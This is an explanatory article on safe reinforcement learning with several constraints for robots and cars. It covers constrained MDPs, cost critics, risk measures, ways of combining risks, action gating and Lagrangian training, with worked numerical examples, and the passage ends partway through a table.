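# Handling several safety constraints at once in safe reinforcement learning

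## Safety limits on robots and cars, and how reinforcement learning states them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. At each step, the program observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements that apply regardless of the reward, such as not hitting anyone, not overloading a motor and staying in the lane. A real machine usually has to meet several requirements at once, and an action that helps meet one can risk breaking another.

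### State, action, reward, policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues, 2024) simulates a robot arm that reaches for targets while a person works beside it. The state holds the position, velocity and acceleration of every joint, plus the motion of the person's arms. The action, chosen every tenth of a second, is one number per joint that sets the joint's next acceleration. The reward is how much closer the hand moved to the target in that step.

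For a car following a lane in traffic, the state includes its speed, its position in the lane and its distances to other vehicles. The actions are steering and acceleration, and the reward is progress along the road.

A policy, written π, is the rule that maps the state to an action or to probabilities over actions. It is usually a neural network. Its quality is its return, the expected sum of all future rewards, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that lie further off:

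$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. The value function V(s) is the same sum for a run that starts in state s, so it measures how good that state is under the policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks only for the policy with the highest return.

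### What the arm and the car must respect

Each joint of the arm has kinematic limits, which are bounds on four quantities. With θ for the joint's angle and a dot for each derivative in time, they are

$$p_{\min} \le \theta \le p_{\max} \qquad v_{\min} \le \dot{\theta} \le v_{\max}$$
$$a_{\min} \le \ddot{\theta} \le a_{\max} \qquad j_{\min} \le \dddot{\theta} \le j_{\max}$$

for position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). The motors also have a maximum torque. Then come the collisions: with the person, with the table, and of the arm with itself. The last two are easy to forget. When Kiemel and colleagues let the simulated arm act at random beside the person, it collided after 3.4 seconds on average, and only 21% of those collisions were with the person. The table accounted for 41% and the arm's own links for 38%.

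The car must keep a minimum distance from other road users, stay in its lane and obey a speed limit that changes along the road. Its tyres limit how hard it can brake and steer at the same time, and its passengers will not tolerate much jerk.

These lists get long on real hardware. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026), about a bicycle robot that drives, balances and jumps, lists seven conditions that immediately end a training run, including a wheel landing too fast, a motor command above its rated torque, a joint reaching its end stop and any contact between the robot's body and the ground.

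Kinematic limits, unlike collision limits, are constants that an engineer can look up in the manufacturer's joint specifications before training starts. They vary from joint to joint, which *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026) attributes to motor inertia, power and the stiffness of the transmission. A program can check each joint from that joint's own motion, but the four inequalities interact over time. A joint that turns at 1 radian per second and can brake at no more than 5 radians per second squared needs 0.1 radians to stop. If it is 0.05 radians from its end stop, it still satisfies all four inequalities but can no longer stop before exceeding the position limit.

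The distance between the arm and the person's hand depends on all the joints together and on where the hand goes next, so it can't be read from a data sheet. The kinematic limits restrict how fast the arm can move away, so they conflict with the distance limit when the arm most needs to move.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard way to write all this down is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) A CMDP keeps the single reward and adds K cost functions c₁ to c_K, one for each safety requirement. A cost is a number recorded at each step, for example 1 on contact with the person and 0 otherwise. Each cost has its own expected total and its own limit d_i:

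$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i \quad \text{for every } i = 1,\dots,K$$

The limits must hold for every i, so a policy that stays far below its limit on table contacts gets no credit towards its limit on contacts with people. The policies that meet all K limits form the feasible set. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that this set is not empty, which is often a fair assumption with one limit but may not be with six.

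### Three strengths of constraint

The CMDP as written limits an average, which is only one way to state a safety constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations. For robots and cars, three strengths of constraint matter most.

**A limit on the expected total** suits accumulated wear. For a factory arm's gearbox, the total over a year matters, and one rough afternoon hardly does. But Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) point out in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that such a limit treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. If each step of contact has a cost of 1, the average cost per run is 1 when every run has one step of contact. It is also 1 when ninety-nine runs in a hundred have no contact and the other has a hundred steps of it in a row.

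A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how much damage can vary between runs when only its average is limited. One action earns a point and does a point of damage, and the other does no damage and ends the earning. Under a limit of 5 on *expected* damage, the best policy takes the damaging action with probability 5/6 each time. Its damage averages 5, but one run in six has none and about a third of the runs exceed 5. Under a limit of 5 that must hold in every run, the best policy does exactly 5 points of damage per run and earns the same average reward. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an electric car's energy use as an example of a cumulative limit, since the total used before the next charger must stay below what the battery holds. A limit on the expected total would be a poor choice here, because a car whose trips use one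 full battery on average will run out of charge on many of them.

**A limit on the probability of ever failing** suits a collision with a person. Nobody knows the person's next move for certain, so no policy that keeps working nearby can bring the risk to exactly zero. The constraint reads

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\,s_t \text{ is unsafe for some } t \le H\,\big] \le \delta$$

where H is the length of the run and δ the acceptable risk. This differs from an expected-cost limit, as *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses, although a suitably chosen expected-cost limit can imply it. The link is an inequality that Wachi and colleagues cite: the probability of ever being unsafe is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. A designer can therefore limit the count and get the probability limit for free, at the price of caution. Suppose each bad run contains twenty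 unsafe steps. Then a limit of 0.01 on the expected count allows only one bad run in 2,000, where the designer would have accepted one in 100.

Discounting gives later failures less weight, so a policy can meet a limit on expected discounted cost and still fail too often late in the run. With γ = 0.99, for example, a collision at step 200 adds only 0.13 to that cost.

**A limit at every step** requires c(s_t, a_t) ≤ d at all times. This suits joint and torque limits because exceeding one even once can break the hardware, and a designer can enforce the limit because it is a constant of the machine. Kushwaha and colleagues also put the car's minimum distance in this class, but the car can guarantee that distance only if other drivers cooperate, since another driver can cut in and violate it without any action by the car.

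### Why one weighted penalty does not do the same job

A simple way to discourage safety violations is to subtract a large enough penalty from the reward for each one and run ordinary reinforcement learning. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the policy is unsafe if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe, and that no formula gives the right penalty in advance for a desired level of safety.

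An example with invented numbers shows why. In each attempt, the arm earns one point per centimetre it covers. It can move fast, with a 5% chance of a collision, move slowly, with a 1% chance, or stand still. The targets are closer together on a cramped bench than on an open one, so the arm can earn fewer points there. The score is the distance in centimetres minus the product of the weight and the collision probability.

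| Bench and weight | Fast | Slow | Still | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open, no penalty | 100 | 60 | 0 | fast |
| Cramped, no penalty | 10 | 6 | 0 | fast |
| Open, weight 2,000 | 0 | 40 | 0 | slow |
| Cramped, weight 2,000 | −90 | −14 | 0 | still |
| Open, weight 500 | 75 | 55 | 0 | fast |
| Cramped, weight 500 | −15 | 1 | 0 | slow |

No single weight works on both benches, because the open bench needs one above 1,000 and the cramped bench needs one below 600. The weight that makes the arm move carefully on the open bench stops it from moving on the cramped one, while the weight that works on the cramped bench results in collisions in one attempt out of twenty on the open one. A cost limit of 1% produces the slow movement on both.

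The limit must apply to each bench separately, though, because a CMDP doesn't control how a combined cost is divided between them. If the designer sets one limit of 1% on the average over both benches, the best policy stands still on the cramped bench, which leaves enough of the allowed risk to move fast a quarter of the time on the open one. That earns 70 points over the two benches, compared with 66 for moving slowly on both.

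OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fare is high enough, the car can earn more by driving recklessly. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

Adding requirements adds penalty weights, which the designer has to choose jointly because each one changes the effect of the others. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties throughout deep learning. In their example, which has only one constraint, on the share of a network's parameters that may be non-zero, searching for an acceptable penalty weight took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method needs one.

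Even a designer with perfect knowledge cannot always find a weight that guarantees the best permitted policy. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a counterexample with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. From the left, a policy can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 under the main reward and −1 under a second reward whose average must not fall below zero. A run that starts on the right earns 1 under both. If 80% of runs start on the left, the best permitted policy moves in a quarter of those runs, which brings the second average to exactly 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0. This mixture can be optimal only if the weight is 1, where moving and staying both score zero. But at that weight, always moving scores just as well, even though it breaks the limit. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) states the general result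 that, for a class of goals that includes constrained MDPs, no fixed reward on states and actions can express every goal.

Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences, which may well include a passenger's comfort. Ray and colleagues address a fair objection to constraints, which is that somebody has to write the cost functions, and a badly written cost gives an unsafe policy just as a badly written reward does. They reply that a cost should carry over between tasks better than a reward, because "do not strike a human" stays valid whatever the robot is building. This is plausible for collisions, but they offer it as a conjecture.

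### From Altman's book to several constraints at once

Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) showed that a problem with finitely many states has an optimal policy that stays the same over time, though it may have to choose randomly between actions. Linear programming can find this policy when the problem is small and its model is known. In 2017, Joshua Achiam and colleagues applied the framework to neural networks with Constrained Policy Optimization. Two years later, OpenAI released its benchmark, and its researchers were surprised to find that simpler methods with adjustable penalties did better than Constrained Policy Optimization. Progress on handling several constraints together has been slower. In 2026, *CORMA*, by Ni, You and colleagues, still described one family of methods, which generates actions from a target reward and a remaining cost budget, as developed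 for tasks with a single constraint.

A safety mechanism can act during training, in the action space, or between the policy and the motors. During training, an algorithm can adjust the weight on each constraint (its multiplier) as learning proceeds, or end a run at the first violation. The bicycle robot's designers ended runs this way, and they introduced the limits gradually because imposing the full set from the start would have stalled learning. Kiemel and colleagues restrict the action space by converting each number from the policy into an acceleration that the joint can still safely take, so even a random policy obeys the kinematic limits. Between the policy and the motors, a separate component can check each action and replace it if necessary. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) describes one that enforces torque, velocity, position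 and collision limits together by solving a small optimisation problem at every control step. Training makes a policy safer only as fast as the policy learns, whereas the other two mechanisms take effect from the first random movement.

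## Splitting safety into separate risk measures

The constraints of a CMDP limit totals over whole runs, but to decide whether a robot arm may make its next movement, a program needs numbers for the current state and the proposed action. A risk measure is any number that indicates how much one safety requirement is at risk of being violated. For an arm working beside a person, safety might be split into the probability of hitting the person within a second, the expected number of steps in contact with the table, and the angle each joint has left before its end stop. These measures have different units, need different data, and are prone to different errors.

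### Costs and the critics that predict them

The most general kind of measure starts from one of the costs in the CMDP, often 1 on a violation and 0 otherwise. A cost critic Q_i(s, a) is a learned function, in practice a neural network, that predicts the future cost of requirement i if the robot takes action a in state s and follows the policy π from then on. It has to satisfy a Bellman equation, which ties the prediction at one step to the prediction at the next:

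$$Q_i^\pi(s,a) = c_i(s,a) + \gamma_i\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_i^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

Here s′ is the next state, a′ the action that the policy picks there, and γ_i the discount factor for this cost. The unit is whatever the cost counts, such as steps of contact, so the value can exceed 1. When the first violation ends the run, as a fall usually does, nothing after it counts:

$$Q_i^\pi(s,a) = c_i + (1-c_i)\,\gamma_i\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_i^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

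This version lies between 0 and 1 and is a discounted probability of failure. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) train it on recorded steps, each with its state, action, failure label and next state. For each step, they compute the right-hand side with an older copy of the network and adjust the critic to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. Repeated updates carry the failure signal back to the actions that led to the failure. The data must contain failures, so they first train in an environment where failing does no harm.

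The discount factor determines how early the warning comes. A collision that is certain to happen in k steps has the value γᵏ. With a risk threshold of 0.3 (the value above which the program refuses an action) and γ = 0.7, the critic's value crosses the threshold three steps before the collision. With γ = 0.95, it does so 23 steps before. At ten decisions a second, the warning comes 0.3 seconds ahead in the first case and 2.3 seconds in the second. The value is also ambiguous. With γ = 0.7, 0.34 can mean a certain collision in three steps or a 34% chance of one right now. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that critics that add up cost over time have a similar problem, because the total doesn't show how soon the next violation may come. It adds extra critics with values between 0 and 1 that depend only on the first violation ahead.

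Old data can make a critic too pessimistic. If the data include the random policy from the start of training, even a careful action looks dangerous, because reckless actions followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train on fresh runs of a policy that the critic already restricts. The 0/1 cost works in principle, as Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, but it gives a learning algorithm no useful gradient. A cost that grows with the size of the violation is easier to learn from, although it may make the safe region look smaller than it is.

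Unfamiliar scenes are the bigger worry. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) scored critics on telling unsafe runs from safe ones by averaging the share of unsafe runs caught and the share of safe runs passed, so guessing scores 0.5. When the scene changed, the score of a critic of Srinivasan's type fell from 0.85 to 0.66 for a simulated robot pulling the middle block out of a stack, and from 0.70 to 0.58 for a real arm plugging in a USB connector. In a third task, carrying a nut to a peg, it scored 0.52 even in familiar conditions, which Shithil and Liu attribute to failures arising in several phases of the task. They use a single cost for dropping the nut, jamming it and moving it out of reach. Separate critics for these failures seem a natural thing to try here, but they did not test them.

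### Collision probability from labelled examples

A network can also learn a collision probability by supervised classification, which trains it on labelled examples. *CoFreeVLA* (Liu, Ou and Zhang, 2026) does this for a robot whose two arms can hit each other or the object they hold. Its network takes the current state, a camera image and the next few planned actions, and outputs the probability of a collision during those actions. To label each example, a program replays the plan with 3D models of the arms and checks whether they touch. Liu, Ou and Zhang generated 200,000 such examples in simulation and then adapted the network on 350 runs of the real robot.

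Collisions are rare in such data, so the typical error is to miss one. Liu, Ou and Zhang give missed collisions extra weight in training and show the network more near misses than occur naturally. Both steps raise the predicted probabilities, so the output must then be calibrated on examples held back from training for a threshold of 0.1 to mean a one in ten chance of a collision.

The short horizon matters more than it may seem to. Within ten steps, a plan either leads to a collision or it doesn't, and a program can check. "Will never lead to a collision" has no such check, because a run that has gone well so far might have failed later. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, get round the missing safe examples by training a classifier F to tell steps from runs that ended badly from steps drawn at random from all runs. With the two groups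 in the right proportion, Bayes' theorem turns its output into the wanted probability:

$$P(\text{unsafe later} \mid s,a) = \frac{F(s,a)}{1-F(s,a)}$$

An output of 0.2 therefore means a probability of 0.25, and an output of 0.5 means certainty, so they limit F to values between 0 and 0.5. The probability still depends on which policies produced the runs.

### Distance and time to a limit

For a joint, the simplest measure is the angle left before the end stop. It requires only a position sensor and the data sheet, with no learning, and its error is the sensor's error. But it doesn't account for the distance a moving joint needs to stop.

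Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time to collision. A hand 30 centimetres away approaching at 1.5 metres per second arrives in 0.2 seconds. This assumes the speed stays the same, so a hand at rest gets an infinite time even if the person is about to reach for something. Liu, Ou and Zhang instead use a network to predict the smallest distance (in millimetres) and the time to the first collision over the planned movement.

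A critic can also learn a margin. In Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, the value of an action is the smallest margin the robot will have at any later moment if, after that action, it keeps this margin as large as possible. A negative value means that a violation is unavoidable. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains such a critic for constraints stated in ordinary language, and its filter allows an action only if the value is at least some ε above zero, to allow for learning errors.

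### Measures of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over the worst share of outcomes, so it reveals the rare severe runs that a plain average hides. For a total cost C and a level α, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_z \Big\{ z + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-z,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

At α = 0.95, CVaR is the mean cost of the worst 5% of runs, in the same unit as the cost. The two arms in the earlier example both average one step of contact per run, but the first makes contact for one step in every run and the second for a hundred steps in one run out of a hundred. Their CVaRs are 1 and 20 steps, respectively.

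Calculating CVaR requires the distribution of the total cost, which takes many runs to estimate, and the typical error is to miss the bad runs. In a sample of 100 runs from the second arm, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that no run has any contact, in which case the estimated CVaR is zero. Srinivasan and colleagues also object that CVaR-based methods give no way to reason about the safety of the policies the robot tries while learning.

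Lederer and colleagues use a smoother measure of the tail:

$$R_\beta(C) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta C}\big]$$

The entropic risk measure approaches the average cost for small β and the worst case for large β. With β = 0.05, the two arms score 1 and about 18. The measure is applied to the safety cost predicted for the next state. Its advantage there is that if it is at most ξ, the chance that the predicted cost exceeds a higher level ξ̄ is at most exp(−β(ξ̄ − ξ)).

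### What separate measures buy and what they cost

With separate measures, each requirement can have its own threshold. A 5% chance may be acceptable for touching a lane marking but not for hitting a pedestrian. Each requirement can also have its own discount factor, as in *Multi-Constraint Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024). Separate measures also let the program respond according to which limit is near. A robot arm should retreat from a person, but a joint close to its end stop should just stop turning.

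Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) directly compared separate and merged risks outside robotics, in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*. Their program repairs faults in a network of computer services. Restarting a database and clearing a cache may both have a 70% chance of fixing a fault, but the restart affects far more services and is much harder to undo. The program scores every repair on how far its effects spread, how hard it is to reverse and how uncertain the prediction is, and rejects it if any score exceeds its own threshold. Its rate of failed or harmful repairs was 11.2%, compared with 15.2% for a version that merged the risks into one number. It also passed 36.5% of decisions to a human, compared with 15.2% for the merged version, and some unknown part of the improvement must come from passing on more decisions.

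Every extra measure brings extra errors, though. If five critics each wrongly refuse 2% of safe actions, together they may refuse up to 10%.

The measures also have different scales. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, has some costs that are 1 for exceeding a speed limit or leaving the permitted area, and others that grow with the depth of the violation. Liu, Ou and Zhang had the same problem within a single network, whose training loss adds a classification error, a squared error in millimetres and an absolute error in seconds. Before weighting, an error of 10 millimetres adds 100 to the loss and an error of half a second adds 0.5, so someone has to choose a weight for each of the three terms.

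### Combining the measures

Suppose an action carries a 0.04 risk of hitting the person, 0.03 of hitting the table and 0.05 of the robot's arm hitting itself. The threshold for each risk is 0.06.

| Rule | Result | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each risk below 0.06 | passes | no single risk is too high |
| Maximum | 0.05 | lowest possible chance that any collision occurs |
| 1 − (0.96 × 0.97 × 0.95) | 0.115 | chance of any collision if the three are independent |
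| Sum | 0.12 | highest possible chance that any collision occurs |

Zhou and colleagues describe a test that requires every Q_i to be at or below the threshold, which is the same as comparing the largest Q_i with the threshold. This prevents any one requirement from being badly neglected, but it doesn't control the overall risk, which in this example may be twice the threshold. To guarantee an overall risk of at most 0.06, the designer must choose thresholds that add up to 0.06, for example 0.02 each.

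The sum is an upper limit whatever the dependence between the risks. This is the union bound:

$$P(A_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } A_K) \le P(A_1) + \dots + P(A_K)$$

It is exact when the events exclude each other. This is common in practice, because a run that ends at its first collision can't have a second. The probabilities that the run ends with the arm hitting the person, the table or itself then add up, unless two collisions happen in the same step. The chance is as low as 0.05 only if every run with one of the two less likely collisions also has the most likely one.

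Multiplying the three risks gives 0.00006, the chance that all three occur if they are independent, which is not useful here. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each one gives 0.885. Zhou and colleagues state that the chance of avoiding every risk is at least this product, but this is false if the risks are mutually exclusive, in which case the chance is 0.88. The difference is small here but grows with the risks. For two mutually exclusive risks of 0.5 each, the chance of avoiding both is 0, but the product is 0.25.

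The terms in a sum also need to be comparable, as probabilities of equally bad events are. Otherwise they need weights, which bring the same difficulties as penalty weights in training. *TACTIC* (2026) describes a controller that plans an arm's movements ahead and multiplies its joint-limit cost and its collision cost by 1,000 each. These equal weights don't make the two costs equally important. The joint-limit cost is the square of the angle by which a joint enters the last 2.5% of its range at either end, so a joint 0.01 radians into that zone adds 0.1 to the total and a joint 0.1 radians into it adds 10.

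With critics that discount later failures, the sum limits only a discounted chance of failure, which can be well below the real one.

### One policy behind all the risks

The worst mistake in combining risks comes from how the separate critics look ahead. It is tempting to ask of each requirement, "can the robot still avoid this violation?" That replaces the policy's next action in the Bellman equation with the best action for that one requirement:

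$$Q_i^*(s,a) = c_i + (1-c_i)\,\gamma_i\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{a'} Q_i^*(s',a')\Big]$$

Consider a car that is about to be trapped between a slow car ahead and a fast one behind. If it holds its speed for one more step, it will then have two choices:

| Next action | Risk of hitting the car ahead | Risk of being hit from behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | 0 | 1 |
| Accelerate | 1 | 0 |
| Whichever is best for this risk | 0 | 0 |

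The first critic assumes that the car will brake, and the second that it will accelerate. Both give holding the speed a risk of 0. Every threshold test passes, the sum and the maximum are 0, and a collision is certain. Careful training doesn't help, because both critics are correct about their own question. In general,

$$\sum_i \min_\pi P_\pi(A_i) \;\le\; \min_\pi \sum_i P_\pi(A_i)$$

so adding up risks that each assume their own evasive policy can only understate the total that a single policy could achieve.

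If both critics evaluate the same policy, the problem disappears. For a policy that brakes half the time, each risk is 0.5, and their sum of 1 is the true chance of a crash. The union bound holds because both probabilities refer to the same set of possible futures.

Russell and Zimdars found the same effect with rewards in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They split a task among several learners, each with its own reward, and a central program picks the action with the highest summed value. The result is optimal for the whole task if each learner uses Sarsa, which learns from the action actually taken next, but not if each uses Q-learning, which assumes that the next action will be the best one for that learner.

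This problem arises when a designer trains a separate Hamilton–Jacobi critic for each constraint, because each critic evaluates the policy that best protects its own margin. Training a single critic on the smaller of the two margins in each state avoids the problem but gives up the separate thresholds. A high value from a separate critic is still a sound reason to refuse an action, because no policy can reduce that risk, but a low value is not enough to permit one, since the policy that achieves it may violate the other constraint.

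The common policy should be the one the robot will follow next. Srinivasan and colleagues use the task policy as restricted by the critic, while Lederer and colleagues use a policy trained only for safety. If the critic assumes one of these policies and the robot follows the other, the risk estimates will be for behavior that won't occur.

### Gating actions with a learned risk

Several recent systems compute a risk for each proposed action and refuse the action if the risk is too high. In CoFreeVLA, the robot's main controller is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A safety gate blocks a movement when the predicted collision probability exceeds an upper threshold, and releases the arms only once the probability drops below a lower one, so that they don't stutter. Between the two thresholds, it slows the arms down.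 Across five two-armed tasks and six such models, the collision rate fell from 0.54 to 0.23, so almost a quarter of attempts still ended in a collision. The success rate rose from 0.45 to 0.61, because a collision usually makes the task fail. CoFreeVLA also predicts distance and time, but only the collision probability controls the gate.

Shithil and Liu check each action's estimated risk and the critic's uncertainty about that estimate. Their critic outputs a distribution over the risk, which is wide where training data are sparse. If either measure exceeds its threshold, a recovery movement replaces the action. In three-hour training sessions on the real USB task, this reduced unsafe events to an average of 15, compared with 32 when the same critic checked risk alone, and raised the final success rate from 0.66 to 0.83. But when they changed the scene, the critic detected only 57% of the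 unsafe runs.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) applies a critic to options (actions lasting several steps) on simulated street maps. On one map, the critic correctly rejects the option of driving up the central road towards pedestrians. The method had 98% fewer violations than PPO-PLS, a competing safety method, when the critic was trained in advance, and 75% fewer when the critic learned during training.

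Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, also let the risk influence the choice among the actions that pass. From the last few observations and actions, a network predicts the near-term risk ρ of each candidate. Several reward critics estimate its value, and the program mixes the highest and lowest estimates:

$$Q^{\text{gate}} = (1-\rho)\,Q^{\max} + \rho\,Q^{\min}$$

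If the estimates range from 4 to 10, an action with a risk of 0.1 scores 9.4 and one with a risk of 0.2 scores 8.8. The program discards actions above a risk threshold, 0.25 in the glucose tests below, and chooses the best remaining action. On a Safety Gym navigation task, the average cost was 37, compared with 110 for PPO, a standard algorithm without safety constraints, but the reward fell from 11.4 to 5.4. A cost of 37 is still about 1.5 times the reference level of 25 that Liu, Chen and colleagues use to normalise their results.

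They tested the same method on simulated insulin dosing, where blood sugar can get too high or too low. Adults spent less time with high blood sugar than under PPO (13.8% instead of 20.5%) but more time with low blood sugar (4.2% instead of 2.2%), although the results varied widely between patients. In adolescents, both figures improved. The gate uses a single risk number, so its threshold can't limit the two dangers separately.

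## Training a policy under several cost limits

A risk gate blocks dangerous actions one at a time, but a policy trained only on reward keeps selecting them. Training under cost limits changes the policy until its expected costs J₁ to J_K are within the limits d₁ to d_K. Most methods do this by putting an adjustable weight on each cost.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method combines the reward and all K constraints in one function:

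$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lambda_i\,\big(J_i(\pi) - d_i\big), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The multiplier λ_i sets how much L falls for each unit by which cost i exceeds its limit. If a policy exceeds any limit, raising the corresponding multiplier lowers L without bound. If it meets every limit, the lowest possible L is J_r, reached when the multiplier is zero for every cost below its limit. The policy with the highest worst-case L is therefore the best policy that meets every limit.

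Training searches for it by repeating four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the reward and the K costs at every step.
2. Update a reward critic and K cost critics with these data.
3. Keep the multipliers fixed and move the policy's parameters a little in the direction ∇J_r − Σ λ_i ∇J_i, which raises L. The limits are constants, so they don't affect this step.
4. Estimate each J_i from the recorded runs and update its multiplier with a learning rate η:

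$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,(J_i - d_i)\big)$$

While a cost is above its limit, its multiplier grows and the policy step gives that cost more weight. If the cost stays below its limit, the multiplier shrinks towards zero. In the earlier example of an arm on two benches, giving each bench its own limit and multiplier would let training find the right weight for each.

### A problem small enough to solve exactly

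With finitely many states and actions and a known model, a designer can skip the trial and error and solve the CMDP as a linear programme. The unknowns are the state-action frequencies x(s, a), each of which is the expected discounted number of times that the robot takes action a in state s. The programme is

$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c_i(s,a) \le d_i \;\text{ for every } i$$

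$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \;\text{ for every state } s'$$

Here μ(s′) is the probability that a run starts in s′, and P is the probability of moving from one state to another. The last equation balances visits, because the robot can be in s′ only if it started there or arrived from somewhere else. The reward and the costs are linear in x but complicated functions of the policy. Dividing x(s, a) by the total frequency of state s gives the probability with which the policy should choose a in s. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction for runs of fixed length.

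The programme has one unknown for every state-action pair, which rules it out for most robots. A seven-joint arm has 10¹⁴ states even if each joint is limited to ten positions and ten velocities.

For an example that fits on paper, suppose a car makes a single decision with three options. The numbers are invented.

| Action | Reward | Collision cost | Speeding cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 14 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
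| Medium | 6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit | | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With only one decision, the frequencies are the probabilities of the three actions. The speeding limit allows the car to drive fast at most 40% of the time, since 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Driving fast that often uses 0.08 of the collision limit, and the remaining 0.02 allows medium speed 20% of the time. The car stops the other 40% of the time. The expected reward is 0.4 × 14 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.8.

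No single action does as well. Always driving fast breaks both limits, and always driving at medium speed earns only 6. Other problems can need a mixture too, because a linear programme that has an optimal solution has one at a corner of its permitted region. At a corner, the number of non-zero unknowns is at most the number of constraints, not counting the requirement that x is not negative. There is one balance equation for each state and one inequality for each limit. Every state that the robot visits needs at least one non-zero frequency, so with K limits at most K are left over for additional actions. An optimal policy therefore never has to randomise when there are no limits, but with K limits it may have to randomise in up to K states, or among up to K + 1 actions in one state, as the car does with two limits.

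The multipliers follow from the mixture. Because the optimal policy uses all three actions, they must have the same score once the multipliers have priced their costs:

$$14 - 0.2\lambda_1 - 0.5\lambda_2 \;=\; 6 - 0.1\lambda_1 \;=\; 0$$

This gives λ₁ = 60 for collisions and λ₂ = 4 for speeding. Each multiplier is the rate at which the expected reward increases as its limit is raised. Raising the collision limit from 0.1 to 0.11 would add 0.6 to the expected reward, while raising the speeding limit by the same amount would add only 0.04. If the speeding limit were above 0.25, it would have no effect and its multiplier would be zero, because the best policy would then be to drive fast half the time and stop the other half.

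The optimal policy still drives fast 40% of the time. Whenever it does, the chance of a collision is 0.2, twice the limit. This is allowed because the limit applies only to the average, which the decisions to stop bring back down. If the limits applied to every action separately, the car could only drive at medium speed or stop, and the best reward would fall from 6.8 to 6.

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy without limiting its average cost. Their method learns a safety value for the current policy alongside its task value and uses the smaller of the two as a cap, so further reward stops counting where safety is low. In theory, the resulting policy stays safe at all times. In simulated control tasks with neural networks, they report violations close to zero, which is weaker than the theoretical result.

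### Why the multipliers oscillate

Suppose a program has to find the multipliers in the same example by trial and error. Its policy step always picks the action with the highest score, and the learning rate η is 100.

| Step | λ₁ (collisions) | λ₂ (speeding) | Score of fast | Score of medium | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 6 | fast |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | −3 | 5 | medium |
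| 3 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 5 | fast |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | −10 | 4 | medium |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 4 | medium |
| 6 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 4 | fast |

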